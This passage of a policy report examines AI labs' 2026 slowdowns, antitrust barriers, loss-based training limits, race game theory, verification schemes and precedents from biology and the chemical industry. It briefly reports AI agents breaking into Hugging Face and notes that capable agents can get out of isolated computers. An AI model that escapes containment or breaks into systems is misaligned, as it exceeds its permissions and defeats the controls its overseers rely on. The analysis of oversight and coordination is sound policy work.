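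*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. RogerDearnaley, replying on LessWrong to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), thought that people who focused on the six weeks were missing what the company gave up by moving these employees. He has a point, because moving staff determines how the company uses the delay, and those employees cannot work on capability at the same time.

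| Step | What it covers | What carries on | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most advanced models | ChatGPT and access for business customers | 11 days, ending 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Sales of its current models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |
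| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research on future capabilities | Training the new model, which comes before the wait | 14 days for each model | The passage of time |

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nothing required him to name a test others could apply, and under the published terms an outsider could not show in January that Anthropic had started training too early.

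Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic calls the wait experimental, and Amodei described it as a small first step towards a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Anthropic can keep using its old model during the wait, so the progress it loses depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would make research 10 per cent faster, waiting 14 days loses about a day and a half of progress. If it would double the speed of research, the wait loses 14 days' progress at the old speed, which the company could make up in a week at the new one. The delay is therefore very small for an ordinary improvement and still modest for a dramatic one. The wait would mainly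 give the company a chance to find something wrong with a model before it helps to build its successor, but two weeks is a short time for that. In Anthropic's biological weapons tests, laboratory studies took longer than the gap between models.

### Who can hold a company to its word

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the most direct legal influence over any of these decisions. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, they obtained commitments about how its controlling non-profit would oversee safety. Not For Private Gain argues that these commitments cover exactly the decisions OpenAI made during the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly to resume training. The attorneys general could in principle act if the non-profit neglected its duties, but that is different from being able to order OpenAI to improve its models more slowly.

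Anthropic's listing on the stock market on 19 November also created legal pressure. A listed company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors about something important, so Amodei would have taken a legal risk by falsely claiming a delay. Ending a real delay early and disclosing it would carry much less risk.

The embedded evaluators can also make it harder for companies to lie. Anthropic has worked with them since September, and OpenAI let in four outside organisations in November. Under Amodei's plan, they verify and report. They cannot stop a training run, and without a law, a company can ask them to leave.

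The federal government has sent mixed signals. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler, and its later Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. But in September President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had temporarily slowed down that same week.

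### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together may violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two rivals agree to delay better products, they may deprive customers of what competition would have given them. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The slowdown prompted an antitrust suit that month, and an argument over whether the government should give the companies a waiver.

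A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a professional body could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was itself harmful. AI companies that defend a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a stronger defence if they agreed only on how to test models, since courts are usually more tolerant of technical standards than of limits on what competitors produce.

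How well a waiver protected companies would depend on its form. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers or rivals can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their damages. Only legislation can give full protection. One existing law, the Defense Production Act, provides a defence to companies that act under a voluntary agreement approved and supervised by the government. Officials used it in 2020 to let competing firms coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

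Supporters of an antitrust waiver can argue that the law now penalizes caution, since a company risks a lawsuit if it agrees with its rivals to slow down but breaks no antitrust rule by racing ahead. The best argument against a waiver is that the companies asking for it already dominate the field, and executives who meet to discuss the pace of training could also find ways to protect their prices or keep out newcomers. A narrow waiver that required officials to attend the meetings and expired on a fixed date would address much of this concern, but the government would have to want a slowdown, and Trump had said that he did not.

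Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone. The companies that delayed in autumn 2026 each acted alone, and legal caution may or may not have been the reason.

### The search for a common limit

To slow down together, companies need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss in an essay on 22 November. Loss shows how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. (Pachocki used the name log-perplexity for the same quantity.)

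*OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and fell below 0.8 with GPT-6. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's researchers saw a model solve a series of hard mathematical problems without special training for them. Pachocki expected further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though nobody could yet predict which ones. The drop from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

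Pachocki wanted developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past a limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal is more precise than anything the company heads endorsed in September, because it ties a measurable level of capability to a safety result that must come first, much as the biologists of 1975 tied riskier experiments to stronger containment.

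Average loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens, the small pieces that a model predicts one at a time. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,200, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Under a common limit of 0.80, only the second company would have to stop, although the models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would also have to test on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it.

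On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but said that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its models considerably more capable.

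Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the theme in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

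His statement lacked the details a rule would need: how to measure how much smarter than people a system was, what the initial limit would be, and who would decide when confidence had grown enough to raise it. Comparing systems with people also raises a problem that Pachocki's limit avoids. Models already outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so the result depends heavily on which tasks count. OpenAI had earlier promised "concrete policy proposals for pacing the frontier soon", and according to The Decoder it also supports an international body that could slow AI development.

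At the start of December, the leading companies were still suggesting limits to one another, nearly three months after their leaders endorsed a slower pace.

### Did progress slow?

Companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available for comparison by 17 November.

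In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The previous best, GPT-6 Astra, scored five points lower. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals a little over four months of progress at that rate. Epoch found that the result exceeded the earlier trend.

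In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR analysed OpenAI's figures and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relation between computing power and loss would have suggested a slower fall. In a separate review of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

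None of this looks like a slowdown, but it is too early to say that the endorsements had no effect. Developers had probably done most of the work on the autumn's models before 12 September. The model that Anthropic delayed will not begin pretraining until January, so any effect on released products will appear later in 2027. METR's comparison begins in early 2026, and most of the period it covers came before the endorsements.

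An analyst looking at the scores also could not distinguish a six-week delay from ordinary variation in when companies release models. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points to Epoch's index, much less than the gap between two successive record holders.

Even if Anthropic slowed down, the frontier would not necessarily slow with it. Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and when two companies are level, one can wait while the other sets the next record. A convincing test would need dated records of when each laboratory planned to start its large training runs and when it did, which only people inside the companies could provide.

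Amodei attributed the acceleration in AI progress mainly to AI helping to build AI, and METR's researchers thought this explained much of Anthropic's increase. According to 苏, Pachocki said that most of the faster fall in loss at OpenAI came from long-running research and more computing power, and only a small part from automation. They were measuring different things, so both explanations may be right. But if Pachocki's holds generally, waiting to use new models in research would leave most of the acceleration untouched.

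### Self-interest and short waits

Critics suspected the companies of advertising their caution before selling shares to the public. Amodei's September essay came about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, which raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. A company that warns of its product's extraordinary power may attract investors while appearing responsible. 苏 reports that in November some people similarly suspected OpenAI of wanting common limits to gain time.

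The timing is consistent with self-interest but does not prove it. Announcing a slowdown is an odd way to raise money if investors believe it and expect it to reduce sales. However, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading cannot show why people bought, but the announcement evidently did not frighten them. If investors reward restraint, a company can sustain it for longer, but they may also have concluded that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic very little.

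Amodei replied that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He is right when the delay is compared with one company's lead over another, but it is small compared with the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year, and its competitors would have to wait as well.

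Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the second essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international agreement, and an immediate pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan might be enough if a year or two of careful work would solve alignment, but not if it takes a decade, because the American lead is too short to allow that long a delay.

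In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the strategy behind the delays. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He considered even the best safety practices on offer woefully inadequate, so in his view the gains in safety did not justify speeding up the field.

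Amodei accepted that self-regulation was not a complete solution. He spent most of the second essay outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under pacing, the government would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. One of the drafts before Congress would allow limits of this kind. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had followed every rule. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions.

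## Why is it so hard for one laboratory to hold back?

A laboratory that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting, while its rivals can go on creating the danger it was worried about. It might do better if they all waited, but only if it can rely on the others to do so. When employees of the leading laboratories asked in July 2026 for help in preparing a slowdown, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Whether the term fits matters, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each laboratory would do better by going ahead even if it trusted the others to wait.

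### Two laboratories, four outcomes

Suppose laboratories A and B must each decide whether to delay their next training run, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, and more points mean a better outcome. If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A is therefore one point better off racing whatever B does, even if it is certain that B will hold back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

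Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous for the laboratory that does it, perhaps because an accident would ruin its own business too, and that this cuts the payoff from 4 to 2.5. A now does best by matching B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A's choice depends on *p*, the probability that B will hold back. Holding back pays if

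3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

The left side simplifies to 1 + 2*p* and the right side to 2 + 0.5*p*, so *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

More rivals make it harder to hold back. If A has four rivals who each hold back independently with probability *p*, and a single racer would spoil the benefit of waiting, the chance that all four hold back is *p*⁴. That exceeds two-thirds only if each rival is at least about 90 per cent likely to hold back. At 85 per cent each, the chance falls to 52 per cent, and A should race.

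### What would change the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked from the general form of this inequality in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in the stag hunt example.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | *p* rises |
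| Shared upside | Both gain more by cooperating | The 3 rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains less | The 2.5 falls |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse for both | The 2 falls |

Changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point in favor of holding back lowers the confidence a laboratory needs that its rival will also hold back from two-thirds to one-half. A law that made companies pay for the harm they cause could reduce both payoffs from racing. If it lowered each by half a point, the laboratory would need to be only one-third confident.

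Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't generally abandon safety to do so. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of a failure. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can rarely judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

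A payoff table with a single decision also overstates the difficulty of cooperating in some respects. Real competitors meet repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who cheats, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system could work as a threat of such punishment, provided OpenAI can tell what the rival has done. But if recursive self-improvement makes AI advance very fast, the race becomes more like a single decision, because the laboratory that cheats may be too far ahead to catch before anyone can respond.

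*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in a repeated race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

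Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They chose it more often if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead. The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need repeating. The setback also hurt only one player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that persuading a laboratory that the danger is high will be enough to slow it down if it can see a competitor pulling ahead.

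### The race to the precipice

The best-known mathematical model of such a race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

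A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

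- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *se*ε/µ.
- The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it loses ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

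| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger here. But extra teams can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Raising µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, from 1 to 2 would remove the danger for two fully hostile teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, since neither would then gain enough by cutting corners.

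Surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous.

These results depend heavily on the model's simplifications. In the model, one team wins everything, safety always reduces speed at the same rate, and the teams know exactly how much danger their choices create. They choose only once and can't make agreements or punish anyone who breaks one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their calculation does not include.

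A newer model allows competitors to respond to one another, and its results weigh against secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and the slower pace are stable, so two pairs of firms in identical circumstances could behave in opposite ways.

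Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest capabilities until it deployed them. Pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that sped up could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. In the 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it only to decide how much risk to take. If firms can also use it to detect and respond to a rival that breaks an agreement, it helps them cooperate. Real laboratories can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 result is the better guide to whether they should disclose what their unreleased models can do.

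### Are the laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Katja Grace, who had studied the biologists' moratorium in 2015, argued in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people had assumed an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her version of a classic arms race, building weapons costs 1 and anyone who builds alone takes 10 from the other side. That is a prisoner's dilemma. She then changed the game so that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each side 10. These are one player's average payoffs:

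| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You do not build** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, a laboratory does best by doing whatever its rival does. Above 90 per cent, building is a mistake even if the rival builds.

Grace also made a rough model in which a developer divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, unsafe AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival was putting all its effort into capability. The developer's best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half the benefit of its safety work would reach the rival. She admitted that her models were flawed and claimed only that it isn't obvious whether racing is worthwhile.

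*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong in August 2026, generalised the argument. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, an agreement to hold back becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. But stability is a weak condition. Just above the threshold, racing alone is almost as good for a laboratory as holding back together, so it would need to be nearly certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Even in Grace's 50 per cent game, a player needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other side won't build.

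Other papers that model the payoffs still find a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two rival economies that each value their own capability minus a multiple of the other's. Whichever pauses alone loses ground, so both race. But that formula has no term for a disaster, which is the point in dispute. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes such a term and concludes that it cancels out, because both sides would suffer the disaster whoever caused it. This argument is good if a laboratory is sure its rivals will build anyway, but much weaker if it thinks they might stop if it did, because its own choice could then determine whether the danger exists.

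Whether a laboratory holds back therefore depends heavily on what the people in charge believe. With Grace's payoffs, an executive who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 60 per cent is in a stag hunt. The second executive has good reason to expect the first to race. A reader of the LessWrong post also pointed out that a leader who expects powerful AI to prevent his own death from old age may think speed is worth a great deal of risk.

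Grace also complained that the word "race" is harmful. She thought it stuck in people's minds more firmly than the alternatives, so they expected the other side to race even when racing would be foolish, and they considered this expectation realistic. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compared developers to cities that rush to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do. The cities don't know whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the fact that they are rushing doesn't show that it is wise.

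The threshold calculation shows how talk of a race could start one. If each laboratory is 75 per cent confident that the other will hold back, both wait. If constant talk of a race lowers that confidence to 60 per cent, both race, although the payoffs haven't changed. Askell and colleagues gave a similar warning about adversarial rhetoric, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race. None of this work measured the size of the effect. Companies with billions of dollars of sales at stake would compete hard anyway, but calling it a race can still do harm if it persuades them that an agreement isn't worth attempting.

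### How a laboratory could know that its rivals had stopped

If Grace is right, laboratories mainly need good evidence about one another. The most detailed scheme for supplying it came in 2023 from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. Instead of stopping everyone on a fixed date, as the pause letter of that year had proposed, they wanted a failed safety test to trigger a halt. It has five steps:

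1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model and investigates it, with outside help if necessary, and puts safeguards in place.
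5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

The scheme could run in four ways, which differ mainly in who has to believe whom.

| Version | Who checks and enforces | Who decides when to resume | What the checking requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Published test results and employees willing to report violations |
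| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together | Tests by a third party, and a way for rivals to see that work has stopped |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by all the developers | The auditor | Access to every participant's frontier models |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator | Outside tests and legal powers to investigate |

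Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, since a developer could simply ignore it. An agreement between developers to pause would be stronger, but a company might decide to pay the penalty and carry on. Such an agreement might also break antitrust law, and the 2026 slowdown did prompt an antitrust suit. They thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and eventually wanted a legal requirement to pause. By late 2026 METR had examined internal material at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the shared-auditor scheme existed, but neither company had promised to stop if METR found something dangerous at the other.

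Proposals for AI developers to pause together when a model fails a safety test leave the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models are "similar" enough to stop. A lagging company might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, while the leader might trigger one dishonestly to protect its position. Developers could also train a model to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined. To catch such a switch, the auditor could compare the two versions' answers to secret questions, or a cloud provider could check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.

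An auditor can test a model that a company provides, but it also needs to know that the company isn't training another one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests checking how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would inspect the records and could interview whistleblowers.

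Safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 per cent. Publication would make cheating harder to hide. It would also reduce the gain from cheating, because a company that used the allowance to improve its models would be paying for research that also benefited its competitors.

Verification is harder still between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the size of new training runs, which both sides would have to be able to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses restrictions on the research itself and envisions inspectors who work for a separate authority, because the countries would not trust each other to police themselves. The inspectors' work should be easier because researchers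 need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the frontier. However, watching those people will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

The checks would also have to improve during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, so a country that cheats can reach and pass the frozen frontier in less time. Suppose a secret training run would take a year when the pause begins, and the computing power available for it doubles annually. The same run would take three months after two years and about 11 days after five, so an inspector who visited monthly could then miss it entirely.

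## What did the biologists have that AI researchers lacked?

From 1976 the biologists had a good reason to expect their competitors to follow the same safety rules. Most of them depended on funding from one public agency, NIH, which could cut off anyone who ignored its guidelines. Rival AI laboratories have no common funder. In one respect, though, AI ought to be easier to govern, because fewer groups are able to work at the frontier.

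| Condition | Biologists, 1974–1976 | AI developers | Episode that shows the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers | Mostly universities and public institutes | At the frontier, mostly private companies | Google DeepMind put a six-month embargo on its researchers' "strategic" papers |
| Who pays | NIH, for most projects | Investors and customers | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and raised $81 billion that November |
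| How many can do the work | Hundreds of groups once the method spread | A handful at the frontier, many more soon afterwards | Two students replicated GPT-2 six months after OpenAI withheld it |
| Defining the danger in advance | Possible from the ingredients: which genes, in which host | Hard, because developers learn what a model can do after training it | The 2023 pause letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4" |
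| Physical containment | Air locks, filters and weakened bacteria | Isolated computers, which capable agents can get out of | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Copying a result | Takes a sample or a recipe, a laboratory and trained staff | Anyone can copy a file of weights | Someone posted LLaMA on 4chan about a week after its limited release |
| Profit from going ahead | Years away | Immediate | OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list weeks after a rival model leaked |

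### Employers and paymasters

Berg thought it mattered who employed the scientists. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, he noted that most people doing recombinant DNA research in the 1970s worked in public institutions, so they could get together and voice their opinions. He added that many issues in science and technology were "beset by economic-self interest". In 2023, Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* applied the contrast to AI companies.

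Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, suspected that new ties between universities and companies were making it harder for biologists to maintain the openness and trust that basic research depends on. If they were right, biologists might have struggled to hold a second Asilomar twenty years after the first.

Biologists in public employment still had self-interest in 1975. According to Yi, two weeks before the conference people at Stanford were worrying about how it looked to seek a patent on gene cloning while advising other scientists to go slow. At a discussion in Berg's office they considered abandoning the application, but the university went ahead with it.

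The sums were small, though. Genentech began its work on insulin in 1976 with $100,000 of venture capital. Berg and Singer recalled that useful products took longer to arrive than scientists had expected, and that growth was steady only from the mid-1980s. A new start-up is not closely comparable to a company like Anthropic, but the gap between $100,000 and $81 billion gives some idea of how much more an AI laboratory may lose by waiting.

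NIH did use its power over grants. In December 1977 it stopped a Harvard Medical School professor from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research because he had no safety agreement on file, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977). He could still use the money for other work. NIH had noticed the missing agreement only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked it to investigate.

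In 1980 a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy without permission from the university or NIH. The Departmental Appeals Board's decision in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) puts the withheld funding at $162,283. The penalty was for breaking the rules on human subjects as well as the DNA guidelines. Still, his funder could penalize him for work done abroad, whereas people who oppose limits on AI often argue that the work would simply move to another country.

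### Containment and copying

AI researchers had no close equivalent to the biologists' weakened bacteria until developers began leaving dangerous material out of training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weakened bacteria tend to die out, but anyone who has a model's weights can train some of the missing ability back in.

OpenAI's ban on internet access during training is a closer counterpart to air locks. Unlike a microbe, which can only drift through a gap in a laboratory's defences, a model that is good at finding software flaws can look for gaps, so the barrier has to improve along with the model.

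A rival biologist who obtained a cloned gene still had to run a laboratory, and a safety committee or a funder could inspect it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only a computer. Ease of copying separates the fields less than it may seem to, because bacteria multiply by themselves, which is why people feared an escape.

### The chemical industry's promises

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is a closer precedent for the AI companies' safety policies than anything the biologists did. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was suffering from several accidents, above all the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

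All the association's members had to take part. They accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but chose their own targets. AI companies would later choose their own danger thresholds in much the same way. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but didn't specify their size, and each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

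*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) measured whether members polluted less. It used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

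Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990. They were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up its members' reductions, but less sure that it had slowed them. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

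Comparing members with non-members showed that Responsible Care was not a success. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept to their earlier pace. A before-and-after comparison would have made the program look successful, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Nobody has as good a comparison group for the AI companies' promises.

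King and Lenox thought companies could use membership to hide poor performance. If outsiders can't tell which members are doing the work, a poor performer gets the same credit as a good one for much less effort. Similarly, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had still published no safety framework two years later.

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. These changes roughly match the study's recommendations. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

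### Why nuclear operators obeyed INPO

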